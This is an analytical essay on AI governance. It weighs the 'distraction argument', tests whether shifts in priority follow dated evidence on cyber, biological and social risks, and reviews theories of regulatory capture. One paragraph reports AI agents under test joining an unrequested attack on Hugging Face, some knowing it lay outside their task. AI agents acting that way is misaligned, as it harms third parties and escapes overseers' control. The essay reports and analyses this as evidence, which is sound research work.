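The year 2023 is a particularly risky baseline for AI governance. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) describes how English-language media amplified discussion of catastrophic risk throughout that year, helped by a public statement in May that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A series that begins at such a peak will probably show a decline whatever happens next. The peak wasn't the same everywhere.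 *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion writing in Sweden, found that long-term risk was not very present there, though it seemed prominent among American developers and computer scientists.

The safest practice is to plot every available year and to give a reason for the chosen baseline that doesn't depend on the result. The year a body was founded is an obvious baseline, but a poor one if critics say the founding agenda was itself the product of capture. In that case the analyst should also report the change from before the founding, using data on whatever body did the work then.

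### The distraction argument

Many claims of displacement assume, without measuring it, that total attention is fixed, so any gain for one risk must be a loss for another. A 2023 essay in the magazine Noema argued that focusing on a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Several other critics have made the same complaint, which philosophers now call the *distraction argument*.

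Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. It has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk (for them, the risk of human extinction) increases hype and investment in AI; lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation; leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks; and leads politicians to concentrate legislation on future systems.
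2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in the debate, but rich industries usually are, and tobacco and energy companies got what they wanted by playing dangers down. Companies' framing of AI risk also includes present harms, as when Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were historically inaccurate and biased. And California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on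 deepfakes and other fake content while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk.

They also reject the second premise, because a regulation aimed at current harms may reduce future ones too. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning bias out of training data could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about losing control of AI. Still, they judge the claims of distraction "largely unsupported".

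That verdict seems right about the general argument, which critics have mostly asserted without measuring anything, but it doesn't establish that distraction never happens. Newsom's deepfake laws show that present harms still got attention, but not that they got as much as they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, though readers can check the paper's reasoning without relying on his neutrality.

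People who worry about catastrophe often make the same assumption in reverse when they say that adding work on jobs or discrimination to a program must weaken its work on safety. They need evidence that the safety work was weakened just as much as the other side needs evidence for its claim.

### Testing distraction in individuals

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction effect in survey experiments that tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about immediate harms, which is one version of the distraction claim. They assigned participants to four groups. Three read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, with one topic per group, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. They registered their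 hypotheses in advance and recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, balancing the samples for gender and ideology.

The February 2024 study had 3,000 American participants, the May study had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study had 4,800 Americans. Headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. In February they also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18, whereas distraction would have lowered it.

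One result did suggest distraction. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. In June, the same comparison gave a rise of 0.11 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.4, calculated roughly from the p-value. A drop as large as the one in May is therefore unlikely among Americans, but the June study had no British participants and can't rule out an effect confined to them.

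These results are good evidence about the effect of a few alarming headlines but weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage. Hoes describes the result cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### From public concern to committee time

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues criticize governance agendas, so a survey of individuals can't refute their complaint. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and the exploitation of workers. They argue that the 2023 British summit and the Hiroshima process, an AI initiative of the G7 group of rich democracies, gave priority to speculative catastrophes and narrow technical ideas of safety. They call the result a "visibility gap" between documented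 harms and the risks that governments discuss.

Their review shows that researchers had documented many harms by 2023. It doesn't measure the agendas, because they didn't count sessions, staff or money at either initiative. A visibility gap is also different from displacement. If an international summit was never going to cover discrimination, its absence may be a failure by some benchmark, but catastrophic risk didn't displace it.

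Swoboda and colleagues defend the British summit along these lines, comparing it to climate summits, which deal with global warming and leave air pollution and lost habitats to others. The comparison works for harms that national regulators can handle alone, but less well for the labor that goes into AI models, because developers draw on workers through global supply chains, as Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out.

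Opinion surveys can't settle this dispute because respondents can call every concern important, which is also why the 2026 polls couldn't show how to divide a budget. A legislative committee that holds ten hearings a year can't give six to each of two concerns, even if all its members care about discrimination as much as they ever did. A foundation with a fixed sum to give away and an agency with one vacant post face the same limit.

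The limits on an institution's time and money aren't always fixed. A committee can make room for a new subject by scheduling more hearings or by holding fewer on another subject, such as road safety. A new risk may attract donors who would never have funded work on the old one. Records are therefore needed to tell whether the resources one AI risk gained were taken from another. For committees, the relevant records are several years of schedules covering every subject, not only AI. For grants, they are the applications a funder rejected as well as those it approved, and what other funders gave the same groups. For posts, they are staff lists that show where people moved and which vacancies stayed open.

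Comparison with a similar body helps separate displacement from a general trend. Suppose one committee adds four hearings on catastrophic risk, and its hearings on discrimination fall from five to two. A neighboring committee adds none, and its hearings on discrimination fall from five to four. Interest in discrimination was apparently declining anyway, so the best estimate is that the new hearings displaced two on discrimination, not three. This estimate assumes that the two committees would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is more plausible if their schedules changed in similar ways in earlier years.

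## Comparing the shift with changes in the evidence about risk

When a body moves staff or money from one risk to another, its leaders often say that the evidence changed. That claim is easier to check than a claim about motives, because most of the evidence has a date.

Priorities follow evidence when news about a risk would change what a body does about that risk, and when the changes it has made fit the news it had. Four checks compare the two:

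1. Direction: did the evidence move the same way as the priorities?
2. Timing: did the evidence reach the body before it decided?
3. Size: is the shift about as large as the evidence warrants?
4. Symmetry: does the body respond to reassuring findings as readily as to alarming ones?

A shift that fails a check loses one possible defense.

Comparing dates requires care because a body may see evidence long before the public does. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that in February it had sharply revised its estimate of how fast AI hacking skills were growing. If it had moved staff into cyber work in March, an outsider relying on published evidence would have wrongly concluded that the decision came before the evidence.

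### How far one test result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of a justified change in belief. Suppose a body thinks there is a 5% chance that a class of AI systems has a dangerous capability. It has a test that such systems pass 80% of the time if they have the capability and 20% of the time if they lack it. A pass is therefore four times likelier if the capability is real, and this number is the *likelihood ratio*. The systems pass, and the new probability is

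(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%.

Of 1,000 classes of systems like this one, 50 would have the capability, and 40 of those would pass the test. Of the 950 without it, 190 would pass anyway. So only 40 of the 230 classes that pass would have the capability. The body's belief should more than triple, from 5% to about 17%, but the systems probably still lack the capability. The body would fail the size check if it announced that the test had proved the danger, or if it ignored the result.

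If the systems fail the test, the same arithmetic lowers the probability from 5% to 1.3%. A body that raises its estimate after a pass therefore has to lower it after a failure, though not always by as much. If the test is so hard that only 40% of capable systems pass, along with 10% of the others, a pass still raises the probability to 17%, but a failure lowers it only to 3.4%. A body that reacts strongly to passes and weakly to failures may therefore be biased, or it may be reading a hard test correctly. One can tell which by checking what the body expected of the test before the results came in.

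### Why spending need not match the probability

As the invented institute's budget showed, priorities also depend on how severe a harm would be and how much of it an extra dollar would prevent. They depend on what others are already doing too, so a body could reasonably move money out of a field just after the risk has risen. Suppose that at first an extra $1 million would cut the risk by 1%. Then the alarming test result raises the probability of harm from 5% to 17%, and companies and other agencies rush to pay for the easiest fixes. The next $1 million now cuts the risk by only 0.2%. As a share of the possible harm, an extra $1 million used to prevent 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%, and now it prevents 0.17 × 0.002 = 0.034%.

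Some work also can't grow gradually. A laboratory for testing models may be a waste of money at a probability of 5% and worth its full cost at 17%, so a moderate change in probability would take its budget from zero to the full amount. These are good reasons for a mismatch, but they are also factual claims. A body that says others are dealing with the problem should be able to name them and show that they were already paying for that work when it made its decision.

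### Cyberattacks and AI agents

Among catastrophic risks, cyberattacks have the fullest record of evidence, and almost all of it points to increasing risk. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished in 6 of 10 the next month.

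In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend too. Task length grows almost sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with nearly threefold at the older one. The exact rate is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

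AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the count as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

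Those 23 successes came from two closely related models attacking one network. They show that these models can reliably break into that network, but they are not 23 independent pieces of evidence about company networks in general. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits that AISI acknowledged. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no human defenders opposed them, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But Help Net Security reports that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British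 company networks unaided.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security company Irregular, supports both the alarm and the caution. In Irregular's tests against real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

Attacks on real targets are better evidence of harm, though it is often unclear how much AI contributed. Canada's government said that intruders in its networks appeared to be using AI-enabled tools, according to Khaleej Times' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026). Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) describes several other attacks on Western governments that autumn, including one that forced the European Commission to shut down some applications. Canadian officials added that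 many of the techniques were well known and that AI let attackers use them faster. Some disruptions should not be counted as AI attacks at all. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* describes a panel on AI-fueled attacks at which a congressional staff director brought up a nationwide halt to air traffic, which the transportation secretary had blamed on a misconfigured router.

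The strongest evidence about loss of control comes from an incident in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, reports that about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though some recognized that the attack was outside their task. AISI had told its models to break into Zero Energy, but nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is evidence about what AI systems will do unasked as well as what they can do. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of others across the major AI companies.

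### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker and more mixed. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) notes that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. These test results are a reason for caution, but they don't show that the models help.

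Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with the leading AI models of the time. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stand in for making a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

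This was reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chance of finding nothing significant was therefore 64% if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% if AI made no difference, assuming the usual 5% rate of false positives. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely should lower their belief in the doubling from 50% to about 40%. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so by the same reasoning, belief in a tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%.

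The details also point slightly the other way. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and an analysis Hong and colleagues added afterwards estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The models it tested were also more than a year old by late 2026. In February 2026, a body could cite the trial as a reason to worry somewhat less about novices, but not to stop monitoring the risk.

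### Fraud, jobs and other broader harms

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), followed a year later. The contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who is skeptical of such warnings, so the report is hard to dismiss as the work of one camp.

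The second edition found that criminals were increasingly using deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) for fraud, and that sexual images made without consent were becoming more common. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialized in simulating the undressing of women. But according to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian summary, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that malicious actors were using AI for large-scale manipulation, and no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental illness. The rise in deepfakes is therefore a good reason to spend more on countering fraud and sexual abuse, but gives little reason to spend more on countering political propaganda.

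The report was cautious about jobs. According to Dnes.bg's Bulgarian summary, *Ще ни отнеме ли ИИ работните места*, it found that AI could not yet reliably automate long or complex tasks. It also cited a study in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months. At that pace, AI would be able to complete tasks of several days by 2030. Three months later, AISI used METR's data and a stricter standard of success to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The same kind of evidence therefore raised concern about both hacking and jobs, but it measures what AI can do, not whether employers are cutting staff. A body that moves money into preparing for unemployment on this basis is acting on a forecast, as it would be if it funded work to prevent biological weapons.

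The case for wider access has little to do with either trend. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while estimated use across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is below 10%. A governance body could fund work on that gap without believing that any catastrophe has become less likely.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Where direct evidence is missing, bodies rely on experts' forecasts, such as those Saeri and colleagues collected. Two results from 2026 show how far off informed forecasts can be. Before the biology trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. The forecast was several times the actual rate for the AI group and nearly twice the actual rate for the other. AISI, by contrast, underestimated what AI could do. It predicted that no model released in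 2026 would break into Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Because the errors are in opposite directions, discounting every alarming forecast or adding a safety margin to every reassuring one cannot correct them. A body that does either fails the symmetry check. It would do better to record how accurate its forecasters have been on each subject.

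### Evidence from people with a stake in it

Much of this evidence comes from organizations that gain or lose by it. A company may exaggerate a model's power to impress customers, or play down an accident to avoid regulation. Bayes' rule shows how much to discount such evidence. Suppose a company would announce a dangerous capability 80% of the time if it were real, but also 40% of the time if it weren't, because the announcement is good publicity. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the announcement raises the probability that the capability is real from 5% to about 10%. If the second figure were 20%, the ratio would be 4 and the probability would rise to about 17%.

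Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes this kind of suspicion. Anthropic had called Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, and skeptics accused it of exaggerating. AISI's tests are better evidence than Anthropic's announcement because AISI doesn't sell models, although alarming results do help justify its budget. But AISI had predicted that no model in 2026 would solve its hardest test, and an institute trying to create alarm would be unlikely to make that prediction.

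METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack raises the opposite concern. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove nonpublic information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. All these pressures favor a milder report, which makes the alarming findings METR did publish more credible. For the same reason, the absence of other alarming findings offers little reassurance.

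In the biology trial, two funders each had a seat on the advisory board. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, might welcome a reassuring result. Sentinel Bio funds work against biological threats and might expect an alarming one. Neither funder had authority over the design. Hong and colleagues also registered their main measure in advance and assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from, which left little room for the funders' preferences to affect the count.

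### What years without a catastrophe show

Nothing in this record comes close to a million deaths. That is evidence that the fears were overblown, though not the proof people sometimes claim it is, and its strength depends on how large a risk someone believed in. A person who at the start of 2023 thought a yearly risk of 20% and a yearly risk of 0.1% equally likely should, after four years without a catastrophe, reduce their belief in the higher figure from 50% to 29%. Four such years have a 41% chance of occurring under the higher figure and a 99.6% chance under the lower.

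The quiet years provide almost no help in choosing between small risks. The invented institute's budget depended on whether the yearly probability was 0.1% or 0.005%, and those years would lower an evenly divided person's confidence in the 0.1% figure only from 50% to 49.9%. The systems also changed during that time, so safety in 2024, when the best models struggled with beginner-level hacking, is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Lesser incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are more informative, because they happen often enough to count.

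### Acting before the evidence arrives

Sometimes waiting for evidence means acting too late. AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's models breached it on its first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A body that starts building tests only after a capability appears may not finish them before the next capability appears. An early shift can therefore fail the timing check and still be reasonable, especially if the harm would be irreversible and the preparation requires few resources.

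Precaution can also be used to justify any budget. A body that relies on it should state at the time what it fears, what harm waiting could do, and what finding would make it scale the work back. For biological weapons, that finding might be a larger trial in which novices using current models do no better than novices without them. The body should also apply the same standard of proof to other risks. If it acts on suspicion about weapons but demands proof about job losses, it needs a reason for the difference. Irreversibility is a good reason where it applies, because deaths are permanent, while a government can compensate or retrain workers later.

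### Which shifts the record could have justified

The table gives a judgment about what each date's evidence could support by itself, leaving aside changes of mandate or values.

| By this date | A shift the evidence could justify | A shift it could not justify |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Building tests for dangerous capabilities, as a precaution | Cutting work on present harms because models had already shown catastrophic abilities |
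| End of 2025 | Moving staff into cyber and biological testing | Cutting cyber work because the danger had shrunk |
| February 2026 | More work on deepfake fraud and sexual images, and a repeat of the biology trial with newer models | Ending biological work because of one trial that few participants completed |
| May 2026 | A larger move into cyber | Treating well-defended networks as already lost |
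| August 2026 | New work on keeping AI agents under control | Treating security against human attackers as a substitute for that work |
| December 2026 | Urgent help for ordinary organizations' cyber defenses | Closing work on fraud or jobs because the cyber evidence had worsened |

Later evidence can't justify an earlier decision. A body that moved into cyber work in early 2025, before any model had completed an expert-level task, can't defend the move by pointing to Zero Energy. It has to show, with documents from the time, that it was acting on the trend or on a stated precaution. Likewise, critics can't use the results of 2026 to fault a body for putting less weight on cyberattacks in 2024.

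## Signs of capture from research on regulated industries

When a shift in priorities fits neither the evidence nor the body's benchmark, someone may have imposed it, or the body may have made a mistake. Economists and political scientists have spent more than fifty years trying to tell these two explanations apart in agencies that regulate railroads, banks and drugs. Their theories are useful here, and so are the many cases in which they diagnosed capture too quickly.

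### Stigler and the search for winners

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly to their advantage. A rule that keeps out competitors may earn a few companies a lot of money each while costing each customer so little that hardly anyone fights it. Companies therefore have more reason than customers to offer politicians money and votes. Stigler's examples included occupational licensing, which lets people already in a trade limit who may join it.

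Stigler also thought that researchers could work out what a law was for by seeing who gained from it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives an example from 1992, when the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large companies already complying with American limits on cotton dust no longer asked for changes to them. He presumed that the companies liked the limits because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. But rules also survive because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public supports them.

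Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists reasons other than capture why an agency's decisions may match an industry's wishes. The agency may be representing people who share those wishes, or the industry's interest may coincide with the public's. The agency may also have good reasons to treat companies differently, such as better safety records at some of them.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's reasoning to AI. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and he would rather rely on older, general law about fraud, contracts and injury than write new rules for AI. His argument gives a reason to expect attempts at capture, but it can't show that any particular attempt succeeded. Carpenter and Moss also object to treating deregulation as the general remedy for capture. They argue that companies now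 try to weaken rules, which they call *corrosive capture*, more often than they try to obtain them. Deregulation would give an AI company what it wanted if its aim was to have no rules.

### The Olney letter and the burden of proof

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised the railroad president Charles Perkins not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the law's new commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal." He predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older, so he thought it wiser to use it.

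Scholars have quoted this letter for decades as evidence that even the earliest national regulators were captured. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction, by one observer with a possible interest in the matter. It is not direct evidence that the commission took the railroads' view. To find out whether it did, a researcher would have to compare the commission's later rulings with the purpose of the law and trace what the railroads did to obtain those rulings.

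Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a quarrel before a murder. If neighbors heard a father and son arguing a few days before the father was murdered, the police should investigate the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone. Similarly, an email in which an AI company's lobbyist predicts that a government institute will "come round" would justify an investigation but would not be enough to prove capture.

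Their own definition is demanding. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

1. Offer a model of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the special interest.
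3. Show that the special interest intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first step requires only a stated benchmark for the public interest, though people dispute whether anyone can define that interest at all. Accusers most often skip the third step, which requires proof of intent. Carpenter and Moss admit that this requirement will make them miss some real cases, and they accept this because they think false accusations are far more common. Someone who believes that most influence is well hidden could reasonably require less proof, provided they also make a weaker claim.

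The Federal Radio Commission is a good test of the third step. In 1927 it refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers attributed the decision to quiet influence by existing stations that wanted to limit competition. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* reports that David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper influence by the stations. The stations would have had little need for it, because every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision. Even proof that the stations had lobbied would not have shown that they changed the outcome.

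### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is *weak* if special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. It is *strong* if the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new agency and policy.

Moss and Carpenter express this as a formula, where *B* is the benefits of a regulation, *K* is its costs, and *C* is the loss that capture causes. If the government requires no minimum gain, capture is weak when *B* − *K* − *C* is above zero and strong when it is below zero. For example, a rule might bring benefits of $100 million and cost $60 million. If capture causes a loss of $25 million, the public still gains $15 million, so the capture is weak. If capture causes a loss of $50 million, the public ends up $10 million worse off, so the capture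 is strong.

The size of the industry's influence doesn't determine whether capture is weak or strong. If a rule has benefits of $65 million and costs of $60 million, capture that wastes only $10 million is strong, because it makes the rule do more harm than good. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that most agencies suffer from some weak capture. In AI governance, then, proof that a company influenced an institute's priorities may be a reason to change them, but is seldom enough by itself to justify closing the institute.

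### Money, jobs and threats

The older theories of capture focus on material gain. Companies can bribe officials, offer them the prospect of a better-paid job, or donate to the legislators who oversee their agency. Some agencies also depend on fees from the companies they supervise. These arrangements leave traces in budgets, donation records and employment histories.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking regulator that seemed to attract fee-paying banks by promising lax treatment. The fees gave the office a motive, but its treatment of one bank, IndyMac, is stronger evidence of capture. The office let IndyMac backdate new capital, which made the bank look sounder than it was and helped it avoid further restrictions. A regulator can defend a lenient rule as good for the economy much more easily than it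 can defend letting one company evade a rule that still applies to others.

Career moves are harder to interpret. Carpenter and Moss mention a commissioner at the Federal Communications Commission who cast pivotal votes in a series of decisions that pleased the industry. Just over a year later, she left for a senior post at a company that the commission regulated. Carpenter and Moss call capture plausible but unproven in such cases. Companies hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules, and may hire strict ones as well as lenient ones. It would help to know how she had voted before any job was in prospect, and how colleagues who stayed at the commission voted on the same questions.

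Officials can take bribes without the bribes shaping their agency's priorities. Officials at the Minerals Management Service were corrupt and took gifts from oil companies, but the agency's policy came from its mandate.

A company may also get its way by threatening an agency with a lawsuit or trouble in the legislature. In AI governance, it could threaten to stop giving a testing institute early access to its models. A successful threat involves no payment, so the records to look for are letters, meeting notes, and drafts the agency withdrew soon afterwards.

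### Control of information

American agencies must consider the comments that people submit on a proposed rule. The law professor Wendy Wagner argues that well-resourced groups exploit this duty by sending so much complicated material that officials and rival groups can't keep up. She calls the result *information capture*. One sign of it is a public record dominated by long technical submissions from one side. Such a record can also arise innocently, because the companies that make a product often know most about it and the agency may have asked them for details.

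Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in American AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, after testing it against comments they had annotated by hand. Then they compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organizations and between the 40 proposed rules and requests.

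Businesses included fewer citations in their comments than any other type of organization. The table shows how many citations each type made relative to businesses, for comments of the same length.

| Type of commenter | Citations relative to a business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 |
| Civil society organizations | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
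| Individuals | 0.62 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Of the research articles that businesses cited, 15.6% came from their own organization, compared with 40.3% for universities. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. This comparison rests on only 117 citations by businesses, and Tran and colleagues offer it as a lead for further work.

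They conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That is a fair reading of the citations, but it doesn't fully answer Wagner, who is worried about volume. The comparison adjusts for length, so a company that sent a hundred pages with few sources would look harmless. Businesses also submitted more comments than any other group, 709 of the 2,664. And a company's most valuable information may be unpublished test results, for which there is nothing to cite. With no paper to look up, the regulator has to take the company's word and so depends on it more.

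Comments are also only one way to reach an agency, and an agency can cite a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. To show information capture, a researcher would have to find a claim that only the company could check, then show that the agency relied on it and changed its decision because of it.

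### Shared identity and status

Officials can also come to see a problem as the industry does without anybody paying or deceiving them. Kwak calls this *cultural capture*. According to ProMarket's summary of his argument, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they think have higher status, and people they know socially. Such an official sincerely believes that what is good for the industry is good for the public.

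Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, presents emails from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, as a rare glimpse of this. The SEC was investigating a mortgage investment that Goldman Sachs had sold before the 2008 crisis. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives. Reid Muoio, who ran the team investigating such investments, argued for restraint in an email that described typical defendants in securities cases as "good people who have done one bad thing." Kidney warned his colleagues against thinking like the people who had created these investments.

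Emails between colleagues are better evidence of what officials thought than anything they wrote for outsiders. But Kwak concedes that the SEC might have lost the broader case that Kidney wanted to bring, so legal caution could have led to the same decision. Carpenter and Moss count sympathy as capture only if companies deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit, and Muoio's email doesn't show where his sympathy came from.

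The most common false sign of capture is ideology. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part of developing his theory was separating cultural capture from regulators' own worldviews. It can help to check whether the official held the view before meeting the industry, and whether the official applies it even when it hurts the industry. Someone who opposes regulation on principle, for example, should also oppose subsidies and bailouts.

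Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied shared beliefs in six hearings on AI oversight held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the 21 witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme. Technology companies supplied the largest group of witnesses, though Leach's count of ten industry representatives among sixteen participants doesn't match her total of 21. She found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI companies advance American values.

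The order of events only partly supports Leach's account. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification. This is consistent with influence, although he could have heard the same claims elsewhere. Leach also pairs a remark by William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA, that the AI genie is out of the bottle, with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken the phrase from Dally's testimony.

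These ideas also came from outside industry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed a call to pause AI development, estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach gives representative examples but doesn't count how often each idea came up, and she analyzed only the hearings, which can't show what senators believed beforehand. Her study is good evidence that companies and senators shared certain assumptions, but it is much weaker evidence about who persuaded whom, and it doesn't show that any law changed as a result.

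### Complexity and dependence

An industry can gain an advantage without flooding an agency with paper if the subject is already too difficult for the agency's staff. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose argument Moss and Carpenter summarize, shows that officials who need specialized knowledge from companies may make decisions that favor those companies even while pursuing the public interest. Those decisions may be the best available if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated. An industry advantage in a complicated field is therefore weak evidence of capture.

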